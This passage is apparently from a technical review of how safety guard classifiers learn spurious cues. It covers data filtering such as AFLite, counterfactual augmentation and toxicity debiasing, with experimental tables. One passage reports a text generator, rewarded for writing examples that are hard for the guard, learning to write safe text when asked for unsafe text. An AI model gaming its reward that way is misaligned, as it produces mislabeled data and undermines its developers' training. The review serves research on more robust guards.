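The true weight of z₂ is 2, so the model with s is more accurate whenever α lies between 0 and 4. In that range, deleting s removes a partly correct guess about something the training data did not cover. Outside that range, the guess is bad and deleting s helps. With more features, the same deletion can help one group of inputs and hurt another.

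Balancing the data does not determine whether deleting the cue will raise or lower the error. Khani and Liang show that for almost any labels and cue values, even when the two are independent, deletion lowers the error with some core features and raises it with others.

They also show that removing one shortcut can increase reliance on another. Suppose the training example has z = (1, 0, 0), y = 2 and two spurious features, s₁ = s₂ = 1. The smallest weights that fit are 2/3 each for z₁, s₁ and s₂. Removing s₂ raises the weights on z₁ and s₁ to 1 each. This happens when the two shortcuts are positively correlated in the training data, as they often are when both are associated with the same label. *MiMu* (2025) similarly hypothesizes that a model may rely less on a strong shortcut when a weak one is also present.

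Guards have far more parameters than training examples, as the theoretical model assumes. But they start from a pretrained language model, so the assumption of smallest weights applies only roughly. In Khani and Liang's image experiments, the difference between the two classifiers shrank as the training set grew.

### Mitigating one shortcut can amplify another

Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2022), in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, found this kind of trade-off in image classifiers. They base their argument on a controlled experiment and don't offer a theoretical explanation. The classifiers had to tell urban car types from country ones. Each image showed a car pasted onto an urban or country background, with a second object added, such as a stop sign or a cow. In training, the background and the object each matched the car in 95% of images, independently of each other.

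One repair they tested was group DRO, which gives more weight to the group of examples on which the model does worst. To define the groups, it needs examples labeled for the cue. The table shows accuracy when the cues are as common as in training, and how many points accuracy falls when one cue is misleading.

| Training | Accuracy | Drop, misleading background | Drop, misleading object |
|---|---|---|---|
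| Ordinary | 97.6 | 15.3 | 11.2 |
| Group DRO, background labels | 96.0 | 4.2 | 26.9 |
| Group DRO, object labels | 95.7 | 31.4 | 0.5 |
| Group DRO, labels for both | 91.6 | 10.9 | 3.6 |

Three other methods that use cue labels did the same. With labels for only one cue, all four methods made the drop for the other cue 1.2 to 3.9 times larger than after ordinary training. The largest increases came from discarding images until the labelled groups were equal in size, which also leaves much less training data. Group DRO more than doubled the drop even though it discards no images.

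Methods that look for shortcuts without cue labels also had trouble. In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (2023), Li and colleagues traced this to the order in which a model learns. After one pass through the data, the ordinary model's predictions matched the background in 82.6% of images and the object in 60.6%. After a second pass, both figures were about 71%. A method that infers the shortcut from an early model's mistakes will therefore find whichever cue that model was using. Adding a second network to find a second shortcut did not help, according to the paper's supplement. In adversarial filtering, the choice of simple classifier could similarly determine which artifact the developer removes.

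### Partial coverage and the Whac-a-Mole effect

*Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) offers a theory of this effect. Each input has a core feature (for a guard, this would be the input's content) and several shortcuts. Each feature points to the right label or the wrong one. The core feature is right with probability p, shortcut j is right with probability ρ_j, and the features are independent given the label. An intervention covers a shortcut if it sets that shortcut at random in every training example and changes nothing else.

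Alavi defines the salience of a feature as the log odds that it is right, so s_c = ln(p/(1 − p)) for the core and s_j = ln(ρ_j/(1 − ρ_j)) for a shortcut. Because the features are independent given the label, the log odds of the label are a sum with one term per feature. Logistic regression on unlimited data learns exactly this sum. A covered shortcut is right half the time, so its term is ln 1 = 0. When the core is right, the classifier is therefore right exactly when

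s_c + Σ(saliences of uncovered shortcuts that are right) − Σ(saliences of uncovered shortcuts that are wrong) > 0.

Cues A and B from the first example are each right 90% of the time, which gives each a salience of 2.20. Suppose the guard reads the content correctly 80% of the time, which gives the content a salience of 1.39. The table shows the sum for prompts whose content the guard reads correctly. A negative sum means a wrong verdict.

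| Prompt | Nothing covered | A covered | A and B covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cues right | 5.78 | 3.58 | 1.39 |
| A wrong, B right | 1.39 | 3.58 | 1.39 |
| A right, B wrong | 1.39 | −0.81 | 1.39 |
| Both cues wrong | −3.01 | −0.81 | 1.39 |

Alavi's main result is that more coverage never lowers accuracy on the worst group, although it can lower accuracy on others. In this example, the lowest sum rises from −3.01 to −0.81 to 1.39 as coverage increases, but covering A alone turns the third row from correct to wrong. A tester who looked only at prompts where B misleads would conclude that covering A had amplified B.

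In this model the weight of B has not changed, but the guard has lost A, which used to offset B's error. In Khani and Liang's example, the weight of the remaining shortcut goes up. Either mechanism could explain the results with the cars. To tell them apart in a guard, a tester could edit only B, before and after A is repaired, and compare how far the guard's log odds move. A larger movement after the repair would mean that the guard had come to rely more on B.

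A developer can leave some shortcuts uncovered as long as the core salience, s_c, exceeds their total salience. If the guard read content correctly 95% of the time, s_c would be 2.94, and covering shortcut A alone would correct every row.

### Imperfect validators

Developers increasingly let one model write the edits and another, the validator, check that the label still holds. Alavi calls it a false accept when the validator passes an edit that has changed the core. An example would be a rewrite that removes a trigger word from an attack and makes the prompt harmless, but keeps the label "harmful". If a share δ of the training examples are false accepts, the core looks less reliable than it is. All groups stay correct only while δ is below

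δ* = (p − σ(R))/(2p − 1),

where R is the total salience of the uncovered shortcuts and σ(R) = 1/(1 + e^(−R)). With p = 0.95 and one uncovered cue that is right 90% of the time, δ* is about 5.6%. With no uncovered cues it is 50%. Unequal class sizes lower the limit.

Training can be much more fragile when the data has no noise. If the core and every shortcut the edits don't cover always agree with the label, a single wrongly accepted edit can lead a classifier trained to fit every example to ignore the core completely. One genuine example in which one of those shortcuts points to the wrong label is enough to give the core some weight again. Regularisation and manually checking accepted edits also reduce the risk.

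### When successive repairs converge

A developer who repairs A, then finds a problem with B, might repair B and see A return. In Alavi's model this would happen if each repair replaced the last one, because covering B instead of A swaps the two middle rows of the table. Alavi's proposed procedure, PEEL, avoids this by keeping all earlier edits and adding new ones. Each round tests the candidate edits on the current model, covers the shortcuts that move its score more than irrelevant edits do, and retrains. Covered shortcuts no longer move the score. If the developer adds the strongest remaining shortcut each time, the process removes shortcuts in order of salience and takes at most as many rounds as there are shortcuts.

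Counting flipped verdicts can miss shortcuts that measuring changes in the score would detect. Suppose the core has a strength of 1 and two shortcuts have 0.8 each, for a total of 2.6. Reversing one shortcut lowers the total to 1, so the verdict stays the same, but reversing both lowers it to −0.6 and flips the verdict. A flip rate based on one edit at a time would therefore miss both shortcuts. In an image test with eight redundant shortcuts, a flip-based search found none of them in three of five runs, whereas measuring changes in the score found all eight.

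Convergence also requires the list of candidate edits to include the shortcuts that matter. When Alavi covered only four of the eight shortcuts, accuracy fell by 42.4 points on images where only the other four were misleading. Data without interventions cannot identify the missing shortcuts. If the core feature and a shortcut both predict the label, swapping their roles gives exactly the same training data, so telling them apart requires outside knowledge.

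The theory's predictions were fairly accurate for deep networks. In tests with four artificial shortcuts in pictures of cats and dogs, 97.6% of the statistically significant accuracy changes went in the predicted direction. The predictions were less accurate when training mixed edited and unedited examples. In a simulation where only half the inputs were edited, the shortcuts covered by the edits kept some weight, and only 35% of the predicted losses occurred. This is closer to what guard developers do, since they usually add new examples to the old ones. Alavi's text experiment also gives little support for searching carefully for the best rewrites. Training on all 12 available kinds of rewrite scored 64.7% on a test with misleading word overlap, compared with 62.4% for PEEL's selection and 59.0% for ordinary training.

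### Predictions for repaired guards

After a developer trains a guard on examples edited so that a trigger word varies independently of the label, adding or deleting that word in a new prompt should change the guard's score less than before. This reduction should be smaller if many unedited examples remain in the training data. If the developer added only benign questions, the improvement may not extend to commands.

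After one cue is repaired, the guard's sensitivity to unedited cues should stay the same or increase. Accuracy should fall on inputs where an unedited cue points to the wrong label and the repaired cue used to offset it, such as harmful questions that contain a trigger word. If sensitivity to unedited cues also fell, that would count against these theoretical models and suggest that the guard had learned more about content.

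**The repair lowers recall where the cue was partly informative.** *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (Joshi, Pan and He, 2022) distinguishes features that are irrelevant to the label, such as punctuation in a review, from features whose effect depends on context, such as negation. Even an ideal reader has to use the second kind, which probably includes "ignore" in a prompt injection. In the example with two 90% cues and 80% accuracy on content, recall on data like the original training set falls from 95.4% to 90% when the repair covers cue A, and to 80% when it covers both. The guard now misses harmful prompts whose content it misreads but which it used to catch by their cues. Khani and Liang saw a similar loss when they masked identity terms in online comments. Accuracy on toxic comments containing "gay" fell by 40 points.

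False positives also rise in the two-cue example, so a test of this prediction should compare recall at a fixed false positive rate. It should also include attacks written without the trigger word. Attackers can leave that word out, so recall that depends on it is less useful than it appears on an old test set.

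## Experiments that filter out easy training examples

Adding examples to balance a dataset works only for cues that the developer knows about. Adversarial filtering instead deletes examples, which can weaken cues that nobody has identified. Its best-known version is AFLite (lightweight adversarial filtering). Researchers have tested AFLite on language and image benchmarks and on a classifier of toxic tweets, but apparently never on the training data of a current guard model.

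### How AFLite works

Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues (2019), in *WINOGRANDE*, introduced AFLite to clean a dataset of commonsense puzzles. It has five steps.

1. Fine-tune a language model on a small part of the data, then set that part aside. Use the model to turn every other example into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text. The embeddings stay fixed from here on.
2. Split the examples at random, train a linear classifier on the embeddings in one part, and record its predictions for the other part. Do this for many random splits.
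3. Give each example a predictability score, which is the share of the predictions for it that were correct.
4. Delete the examples with the highest scores, up to k per round, as long as they score at least a cutoff τ.
5. Go back to step 2 with the remaining examples. Stop when fewer than k of them reach the cutoff, or when the dataset has shrunk to a chosen size.

Sakaguchi and colleagues applied this method to about 47,000 puzzles. Each round used 64 classifiers, each trained on 10,000 puzzles, with k = 500 and τ = 0.75.

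Suppose a guard developer used the same settings on 47,000 prompts, including a harmful one that begins "Write a blog post". Each classifier trains on 10,000 prompts, so about 50 of the 64 classifiers predict this prompt's label without having trained on it. If 46 of the 50 call it harmful, its score is 46/50, or 0.92. That is above the cutoff, but the prompt stays in the dataset for that round if 500 others score higher. By a later round, the filter has removed many other harmful prompts that begin with "Write", so the word predicts the label less reliably. If only 35 of 50 classifiers are now right, the score is 0.70, which is below the cutoff, and the filter keeps the prompt in that round.

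*Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases* (Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2020) presents AFLite as an approximation of an ideal filter. The ideal filter would find the subset, of at least a given size, for which a linear classifier is least accurate at labelling unseen examples from their embeddings. The average score over a dataset estimates this accuracy. There are far too many subsets to check, so AFLite removes the most predictable examples a slice at a time.

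The invented dataset with two cues, a trigger word and the imperative form, shows the appeal of filtering. If the classifiers can see only those cues, they correctly label the 405 harmful prompts that have both and the 405 benign prompts that have neither. Deleting 400 from each group leaves 100 harmful and 100 benign prompts in the dataset, with every combination of cues equally common in the two classes. Reaching the same balance by adding data took 1,600 new prompts and required the developer to know both cues. However, filtering discards 80% of the original data.

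Real embeddings also carry information about content. Le Bras and colleagues tested AFLite on artificial data that avoided this problem. The points lay in concentric circles, which no straight line can separate, and 75% of them had extra features that gave the label away. In the version with the widest gap between the classes, filtering lowered a linear classifier's accuracy from 83.5% to 50.7% and a more flexible classifier's from 97.0% to 90.7%. AFLite removed the simple cue and left most of the complicated signal. Harm in a prompt is probably not a complicated signal in this sense, because step 1 trains the embedding model to predict the same labels. A linear classifier may then label a prompt correctly because the prompt asks for help with arson, and AFLite would still delete that prompt.

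### Accuracy before and after filtering

In WinoGrande, AFLite left 12,282 puzzles, 9,248 of them for training. The language model RoBERTa scored 79.1% on the filtered test puzzles, and people scored 94.0%. But RoBERTa reached that score only after training on the full set of 40,938 training puzzles, including those the filter had rejected. When Sakaguchi and colleagues trained it on the 9,248 filtered puzzles alone, it did no better than chance. Lack of data cannot be the main reason, since training on 10,234 puzzles from the full set was enough to score 74.7%. The model must have learned something from the rejected puzzles that also helped with the hard ones.

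Le Bras and colleagues got better results on SNLI, a dataset for deciding whether one sentence follows from another. They trained RoBERTa separately on all 550,000 examples, on the 182,000 left after AFLite filtering, and on a random 182,000. They then tested each model, without further training, on datasets that other researchers had built. Three of the tests come from HANS, a collection of sentence pairs that share words or structure although the second sentence does not follow from the first. The table gives accuracy in percent.

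| Test | All data | Random third | Filtered third |
|---|---|---|---|
| HANS, shared words | 88.4 | 56.6 | 94.1 |
| HANS, shared word sequence | 28.2 | 19.6 | 46.3 |
| HANS, shared phrase | 21.7 | 13.8 | 38.5 |
| World knowledge | 51.8 | 56.4 | 53.9 |
| Stress test, competence | 77.9 | 68.4 | 79.1 |
| Stress test, typos | 79.8 | 78.6 | 79.5 |

Filtering helped a lot on HANS, which targets shortcuts that SNLI encourages, and made little difference elsewhere. HANS scores vary widely between training runs. On ImageNet-A, a set of difficult photographs, an image classifier trained on the filtered 40% of the data scored 10.4%, which was better than the 8.5% it scored after training on a random 40% but much worse than the 20.6% it scored after training on all of the data.

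Le Bras and colleagues also filtered SNLI more strictly, keeping 92,000 training examples, and filtered the test set too. Model accuracy on SNLI itself fell from 92.6% to 62.6%, mostly because the test was harder. Human accuracy also fell, from 88.1% to 77.8%, so some of the remaining examples are probably ambiguous or wrongly labelled.

### Filtering a toxicity classifier

In *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection*, Zhou, Sap and colleagues (2021) ran the closest thing to a test on a guard model. They fine-tuned RoBERTa on 86,000 tweets, 32,000 of them toxic, and looked for two kinds of shortcut. Lexical bias means flagging a tweet because it contains a swear word or the name of a minority group. Dialect bias means flagging a tweet because it has features of African American English.

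Zhou and colleagues compared AFLite with DataMaps, which tracks a model's confidence in the correct label during training. Examples count as easy if confidence stays high, hard if it stays low, and ambiguous if it fluctuates. Each filtered dataset contained a third of the original tweets, with the same proportion of toxic ones. They also tested an ensemble method called learned-mixin. It trains the main model alongside a classifier that sees only the suspected cue, then discards that classifier. The table gives, in percent, overall accuracy and the false positive rates for tweets with inoffensive identity terms, tweets with swear words, and tweets in African American English.

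| Training | Accuracy | Identity terms | Swear words | Dialect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, all tweets | 94.2 | 10.2 | 64.7 | 16.8 |
| Random third | 94.1 | 9.3 | 67.2 | 16.7 |
| AFLite third | 93.9 | 11.3 | 68.0 | 16.8 |
| DataMaps, ambiguous | 94.3 | 7.4 | 64.4 | 16.0 |
| DataMaps, hard | 94.5 | 6.3 | 62.0 | 13.7 |
| DataMaps, easy | 94.0 | 5.9 | 60.3 | 19.5 |
| Learned-mixin, swear words | 89.7 | 14.0 | 43.7 | |
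| Learned-mixin, all listed words | 90.4 | 11.2 | 44.6 | |
| Learned-mixin, dialect | | | | 16.1 |

AFLite weakened the correlation between swear words and the toxic label from 0.67 to 0.60, but it did not reduce any of these false positive rates, including the rate for harmless swearing. In the easy tweets selected by DataMaps, the correlation rose to 0.77, yet the classifier trained on them had fewer false positives on swear words than classifiers trained on any other filtered version. A weaker correlation in the data is therefore poor evidence that the classifier relies less on the cue.

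Learned-mixin cut false positives on swear words by about 20 points but also lowered accuracy by four to five points. For the version that covered all listed words, F1 on tweets with swear words fell from 97.3 to 90.4, so it was probably missing toxic tweets too. When Zhou and colleagues put the word-only classifier back at test time, accuracy returned to about 94.2%, which suggests that, as intended, the main model had not learned to use the swear words itself. Learned-mixin also did better than ordinary training on a set of toxic sentences with almost no swearing, while the filtered classifiers did not, but all of the models did badly on that set.

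Relabelling worked best for dialect. Zhou and colleagues had GPT-3 rewrite tweets from African American English into the English more typical of white Americans. If a classifier labelled the rewritten version of a toxic tweet non-toxic, they changed the original's label to match. They relabelled 954 of 8,260 tweets this way, and agreed with 84% of the changes in a sample of 50. The false positive rate on the dialect fell to 12.7%. On tweets from authors who had reported their race, an ordinarily trained model flagged 12.6% of those by African Americans and 7.2% of those by white people, a gap of 5.4 points. Relabelling reduced the gap to 3.7 points. AFLite reduced it to 4.3, but training on a random third of the data already reduced it to 5.0.

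Relabelling had an advantage in this comparison because it targeted one dialect and changed labels only from toxic to non-toxic. But it also addressed a cause that filtering cannot, since if annotators mistake a dialect for rudeness, deleting some of their labels leaves the rest just as biased. Much of the bias in guard data comes from generators and mixed sources, which is closer to SNLI, so filtering might work better on guard data than it did on tweets.

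Filtering failed differently on a second dataset, whose makers had collected tweets by searching for terms from a hate speech list. About 83% of the tweets were toxic. AFLite raised the correlation between toxicity and swear words from 0.26 to 0.28, and between toxicity and dialect from 0.41 to 0.42. Guard developers who collect attacks by keyword could run into the same problem.

### Plain harm among the easy examples

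A request for bomb-making instructions is easy to classify because it is plainly harmful, and a guard has to catch it. In *Safety Through Reasoning*, Sreedhar, Rebedea and Parisien (2025) ran a trained guard four times on each example in WildGuard's training data, and all four verdicts were correct for 85% of the examples. A strict filter could delete most of these. Le Bras and colleagues acknowledge that AFLite may remove examples that are genuinely easy.

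One argument for filtering is that the easy examples are redundant. Sreedhar and colleagues trained one guard on 5,000 random examples and another on the full set, and the two had almost the same average F1 (0.842 and 0.841). *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (2026) describes a small guard that came within 0.6 points of the 1-billion-parameter GuardReasoner with a quarter of its training data. But a random sample keeps the usual mixture of easy and hard cases, so its success doesn't show that AFLite, which changes that mixture, is safe to use. The toxicity experiment is better support, since the classifier trained only on hard tweets lost no accuracy. The WinoGrande result, however, suggests that easy examples are not redundant. A developer could compromise by exempting a fixed number of easy examples in each harm category from deletion.

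### Label errors among the hard examples

A mislabelled example is hard to predict, so a filter tends to keep it. If 3% of a dataset's labels are wrong and a filter deletes two thirds of the data but none of the errors, 9% of the remaining labels are wrong. Filters don't always keep mislabelled examples, though. When Le Bras and colleagues flipped some labels in one of their artificial datasets, AFLite removed most of those points, presumably because the wrong labels agreed with the cue.

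Errors of this kind seem common in guard data. Liu and colleagues had three people relabel benchmark items that GuardReasoner had supposedly got wrong. With the corrected labels, the 8-billion-parameter version's F1 on prompts rose from 81.1 to 89.9, while Llama Guard 3 gained less than a point. The annotators could see GuardReasoner's verdict and explanation, which may have swayed them, and relabelling only the items that counted against GuardReasoner favours it. Even so, the annotators overturned the labels of many "hard" items.

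Some guard developers therefore do the opposite of AFLite. *Lightweight Safety Guardrails via Synthetic Data and RL-guided Adversarial Training* (Ilin, Matevosyan and colleagues, 2025) describes a small guard from Apple. Its developers trained a model with a loss that clusters the examples by difficulty, then deleted the most difficult cluster as likely errors. F1 rose on all four test sets, including from 0.492 to 0.589 on ToxicChat. The area under the precision-recall curve, which does not depend on a threshold, fell slightly on ToxicChat (from 0.442 to 0.434) and rose on WildGuard's test set (from 0.899 to 0.931). Part of the F1 improvement may only reflect a change in how readily the guard flags content. On HarmBench, the F1 scores imply that recall rose from 73% to 98%, but that test has no benign prompts and so cannot reveal extra false positives.

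Ilin and colleagues also rewarded a text generator for writing examples that were difficult for the guard model. The generator soon learned to produce safe text when asked for unsafe text, and vice versa, so the examples were mislabeled.

### The choice of filtering model

AFLite deletes different examples depending on which model supplies the embeddings. Le Bras and colleagues filtered SNLI with three models, then trained and tested RoBERTa on each filtered version. Its accuracy was 78.9% after filtering with an older model based on word vectors, 71.4% with BERT and 62.6% with RoBERTa itself. A weak filtering model leaves patterns that a stronger classifier can still use. Using a stronger model for filtering removes more of these patterns, but it is also more likely to delete examples because their labels can be predicted from their content.

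Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026), in *Judging by the Cover*, used six features, such as the number of negations and the length of the answer, instead of embeddings to clean TruthfulQA, a benchmark that pairs a true and a false answer to each question. A classifier given only these features, and not the question, picked out true answers with an AUROC of 0.715. Their method repeatedly removes the pair that most reinforces the overall pattern, and afterwards puts back any pair that does not push the AUROC above a chosen limit. It kept 476 of 790 pairs and lowered the AUROC to 0.528. A developer can check what such a filter removed, but the filter misses cues that its features don't cover. Namjoo and colleagues cleaned a test, so their results do not show how a model trained on the cleaned data would behave.

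### Too little balance and too much

Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, argue that filtering cannot completely solve the problem. Their example is a function of two binary inputs that is 1 when exactly one input is 1. Each input is balanced on its own, but together they determine the answer. Balancing the pairs as well would mean including every pair once with each answer, which would leave nothing to learn. Similarly, a text dataset balanced for every combination of words, up to the length of its longest document, contains no information about the labels.

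AFLite's linear classifiers cannot learn this function from the two inputs, so AFLite would keep the examples that teach it. A filtering model that could learn the function would delete them. Developers therefore have to filter enough to remove shortcuts without removing what the model needs to learn, and Schwartz and Stanovsky doubt that an algorithm can find that balance, or that it exists. They accept that filtering removes some shortcuts and can improve generalization. RoBERTa's failure after training only on the filtered WinoGrande puzzles suggests that filters can remove too much in practice.

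They also question whether removing every correlation is desirable, because people rely on default meanings when context is missing, and a model without defaults would be worse at ambiguous text. They would rather models abstain or ask for clarification when unsure. A guard can do something similar by sending uncertain cases to a person, though this is slow and expensive.

### How current guards use difficulty

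Several recent guards were trained with extra emphasis on hard examples, without deleting the easy ones. Liu and colleagues first trained GuardReasoner on all 127,544 examples. They then sampled several outputs for each example and selected the examples whose outputs included both right and wrong verdicts. In a second round, they trained the guard to prefer the right output to the wrong one, giving examples with more errors more weight, within a range of 0.8 to 1.2. This second round raised average F1 by 0.7 to 1.0 points, depending on the size of the guard, although the smallest version got worse at judging prompts.

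Sreedhar and colleagues selected examples that their guard got right in two or three of four attempts, added copies to the full training set, and trained again. They report a gain of 0.5%, which is about the same as the variation between repeated runs. Reinforcement learning on the same examples lowered the overall score. Both groups left out examples that the guard always got wrong, which should exclude many labelling errors.

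This kind of selection probably does little to remove shortcuts. In the dataset with two cues, at least one cue is misleading in 190 of the 1,000 prompts. Adding a second copy of those prompts lowers the accuracy of classifying prompts by the trigger word alone from 90% to 83%, whereas the filtering described earlier lowers it to 50%. Neither Liu and colleagues nor Sreedhar and colleagues measured whether their guards relied less on any particular cue.

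A test of AFLite on a guard model would need a random subset of the same size for comparison, since random deletion alone changed several of the results for tweets. AFLite also would not provide counterexamples to the refusal cue in WildGuard's data. Every refusal of a harmful prompt there is labeled "unharmful", so filtering could make refusals rarer, but the remaining ones would all still have that label.

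## Experiments that add counterfactual pairs to the training data

Filtering weakens a cue by deleting examples, which can remove plainly harmful prompts from the training data. Counterfactual data augmentation keeps every example and adds an edited version of each. Researchers first tried this on film reviews and online comments, with people writing the edits. Some guard developers now use language models to write hundreds of thousands of them.

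### Two kinds of edit

A cue edit changes a suspected cue in a message and keeps the label. For example, "My neighbour is a gay man who grows tomatoes" becomes "My neighbour is a straight man who grows tomatoes", and both are labelled benign. If every training message that contains one of these terms is paired with an otherwise identical copy that contains the other, a guard cannot learn that "gay" makes a message more harmful than "straight" does.

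A label edit changes the part of a text that determines its label and keeps as much of the rest as possible. For example, "Write a text message that pretends to be from a bank and asks for a PIN" is a request for help committing fraud, while "Write a poster about text messages that pretend to be from a bank and ask for a PIN" is a request for help preventing it. Both are commands and share most of their words, so a guard model can't distinguish them by sentence form or by the word "PIN".

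The difference is visible in the invented dataset of 1,000 prompts, where a trigger word and the imperative form each match the label 90% of the time. If the developer copies every prompt with its label, then adds the trigger word to the copies that lack it and deletes it from the rest, flagging by the word is right 50% of the time, but flagging by the imperative form is still right 90% of the time. If the developer instead gives every prompt a partner with the opposite label and the same two cues, every combination of cues occurs equally often under both labels. The second method takes 1,000 new prompts, compared with 1,600 to balance the cues by hand, and the developer does not have to know what the cues are.

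The calculation assumes that the person or model writing the partner does not change either cue. Label edits also teach a guard only about the features they change, as Joshi and He's linear model predicts.

### Film reviews with the opposite verdict

In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) paid crowd workers to reverse the sentiment of film reviews, and therefore the label, while keeping the text coherent and making no unnecessary changes. One worker changed a score of 3 stars out of 10 to 8. The workers produced 2,440 revised reviews, of which 1,707 were used for training. Each revision took about five minutes and cost 65 cents.

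The table gives the accuracy, in percent, of two classifiers. The Bi-LSTM is a small network trained only on the reviews, while BERT had already been trained on a large body of text.

| Training reviews | Bi-LSTM, original reviews | Bi-LSTM, revised reviews | BERT, original reviews | BERT, revised reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,700 original | 79.3 | 55.7 | 87.4 | 82.2 |
| 1,700 revised | 62.5 | 89.1 | 80.4 | 90.8 |
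| 3,400 original | 80.4 | 59.6 | 90.2 | 86.1 |
| 1,700 of each | 81.5 | 92.0 | 88.5 | 95.1 |

The Bi-LSTM did little better than guessing on revised reviews until it trained on some. However, the same pool of workers wrote the training and test revisions, so revised reviews are a weak test, and text from other sources is a better one. Compared with training on 3,400 original reviews, training on the pairs raised the Bi-LSTM's accuracy from 65.9% to 82.7% on Amazon product reviews and from 55.3% to 68.7% on tweets. BERT gained less, rising from 80.0% to 85.1% on the Amazon reviews and from 79.3% to 82.9% on tweets. If pretraining already removes some of the dependence on shortcuts, guards built on much larger language models may gain less still.

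Kaushik and colleagues also found that a linear classifier trained on the original reviews treated "romantic" as a sign of a good review and "horror" as a sign of a bad one. Workers had no reason to edit these words, so in the combined data the words appeared about equally often under both labels and lost their weight in the classifier.

A second experiment used the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, where classifiers can often guess the answer without seeing the first sentence. A Bi-LSTM that saw only the second sentence scored 60.2% after training on 8,300 original examples. It scored 44.0% after training on a set of the same size that consisted mostly of revisions. With revisions alone it scored 32.4%, slightly below the 34.7% it would get by always choosing the most common answer, so the revisions had nearly eliminated the shortcut. But BERT, which saw both sentences,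 scored lower on ordinary examples after training on the mixture (73.5%) than after training on originals (77.8%).

BERT could tell a revised review from an original 77.3% of the time, so the edits left detectable traces. These traces did no harm here because half of the originals were positive and workers reversed the sentiment of every review, so half of the revisions were positive too. If workers had only turned negative reviews into positive ones, any trace of editing would have become a new cue for "positive".

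### Contrast sets as tests

Edits that change an example's correct label can also test a classifier. In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) asked researchers who knew a dataset well to edit examples from its test set, making small changes that usually alter the correct answer. An example and its edited versions form a contrast set. The term has a looser meaning when applied to XSTest or OR-Bench, whose safe prompts resemble harmful prompts in general but need not be paired with specific ones.

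The main measure for contrast sets is consistency, the share of sets in which the model classifies every member correctly. A model that relies on a shortcut will find it much harder to score well on consistency than on accuracy. For example, a guard that uses only cues shared by a harmful prompt and its benign partner gives both the same verdict, so its accuracy is 50% and its consistency is 0%.

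Gardner and colleagues built contrast sets for ten datasets. BERT's accuracy on film reviews was 93.8% on the original test and 84.2% on the edited reviews, and it labelled both reviews correctly in 77.8% of pairs. The two error rates add up to 22.0%, almost exactly the 22.2% of pairs that BERT failed, which suggests that it gave both reviews the same label in nearly every failed pair. On a reading test that requires arithmetic, another model's score fell from 79.9 to 54.2. The edited examples were not much harder for people, whose accuracy on film reviews was 94.3% before the edits and 93.9% after.

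A contrast set can reveal a model's errors near the edited examples, but a high score doesn't confirm that the model judges correctly, because the editors can try only a few of the possible changes. Gardner and colleagues also advise against training on contrast sets made in the same way as the test set, since a model could learn the editors' habits.

### Identity terms in toxicity classifiers

The earliest relevant work on harmful text, *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (Dixon, Li and colleagues, 2017), did not use counterfactual pairs. It studied a classifier trained on 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. The classifier gave high toxicity scores to sentences such as "I am a gay man". The word "gay" appeared in 3% of toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments. About a tenth of all comments were toxic, so more than half of those containing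 "gay" must have been toxic.

Dixon and colleagues added 4,620 passages from Wikipedia articles that contained the overrepresented identity terms. They assumed that article text was not toxic, and a check of 1,000 passages confirmed this for 99.5%. They also matched the balance of labels within each range of lengths, because toxic comments tended to be short. For a control model, they added 4,620 random passages from the same source.

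To measure the effect, they put identity terms into sentence templates and compared the false positive rate for each term t with the overall rate:

false positive equality difference = Σ |FPR − FPR_t|

The sum fell from 74.13 to 52.94 with the targeted passages and rose to 77.72 with the random ones, so the improvement came from the identity terms in the new text. AUROC on ordinary comments barely changed (0.960 before and 0.959 after). The sum can fall without the classifier becoming more accurate, since a classifier that wrongly flagged every term equally often would score a perfect 0. But AUROC on the templates also rose, from 0.952 to 0.960.

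All the new passages were benign encyclopaedia text, so their style became a cue for "non-toxic". The template sentences are not written in that style, so a classifier that had learned only that cue would not have improved on them.

*Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness* (2018) edits the cues directly, for example by replacing "gay" with "straight". It compares three remedies: hiding identity terms from the classifier, adding the swapped copies to the training data, and adding a penalty to the loss when the classifier scores the two versions differently. The evaluation includes identity terms left out of the training edits, to test whether a remedy also works for terms the developer didn't list.

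Automatically swapping group terms can produce wrong labels when the copy keeps the original's label. For example, a joke that relies on a stereotype about one group may be meaningless about another. *Improving Counterfactual Generation for Fair Hate Speech Detection* (2021) therefore considers whether the terms are interchangeable in each sentence. It measures fairness as the sum of |g(x) − g(x′)| over all pairs, where x is the original sentence, x′ is its copy and g is the classifier's raw score. As with the measure used by Dixon and colleagues, a useless classifier can do well on this one, in this case by giving every sentence the same score.

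### Better detection with more false positives

In *Counterfactually Augmented Data and Unintended Bias*, Sen, Samory and colleagues (2022) tested whether training on edits that flip a post's label makes classifiers of sexism and hate speech more likely to flag harmless posts about women and minorities. They trained BERT and a simpler word-counting model with and without the edited examples. They then evaluated the models on real posts containing gender or identity words, taken from other datasets, and on HateCheck, a set of short written cases that includes many harmless uses of such words.

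The table gives BERT's results in percent, before and after Sen and colleagues replaced part of the training data with edited examples. Macro F1 averages the F1 scores of the two classes. The last column, calculated from the paper's error rates, averages recall and the share of harmless posts that the model passes. A model that flags posts at random scores 50 on this average, however many it flags.

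| Task and test | Macro F1 | False positive rate | Recall | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexism, real posts | 57 → 65 | 16 → 37 | 36 → 67 | 60.0 → 65.0 |
| Sexism, HateCheck | 49 → 53 | 32 → 49 | 43 → 59 | 55.5 → 55.0 |
| Hate speech, real posts | 60 → 65 | 36 → 43 | 56 → 76 | 60.0 → 66.5 |
| Hate speech, HateCheck | 67 → 88 | 24 → 8 | 65 → 87 | 70.5 → 89.5 |

F1 rose in all four comparisons, and false positives rose in three of them. For the word-counting model, both rose in all four of its comparisons. So in seven of the eight cases, the augmented models did better on unfamiliar data and also flagged more harmless uses of identity words.

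Much of the change comes from flagging more posts of every kind. This explains the entire rise in F1 on the HateCheck sexism test, where balanced accuracy did not improve. The other three rows show better separation between the classes. A higher threshold might have kept part of that gain without the extra false positives, but Sen and colleagues did not compare recall at a fixed false positive rate.

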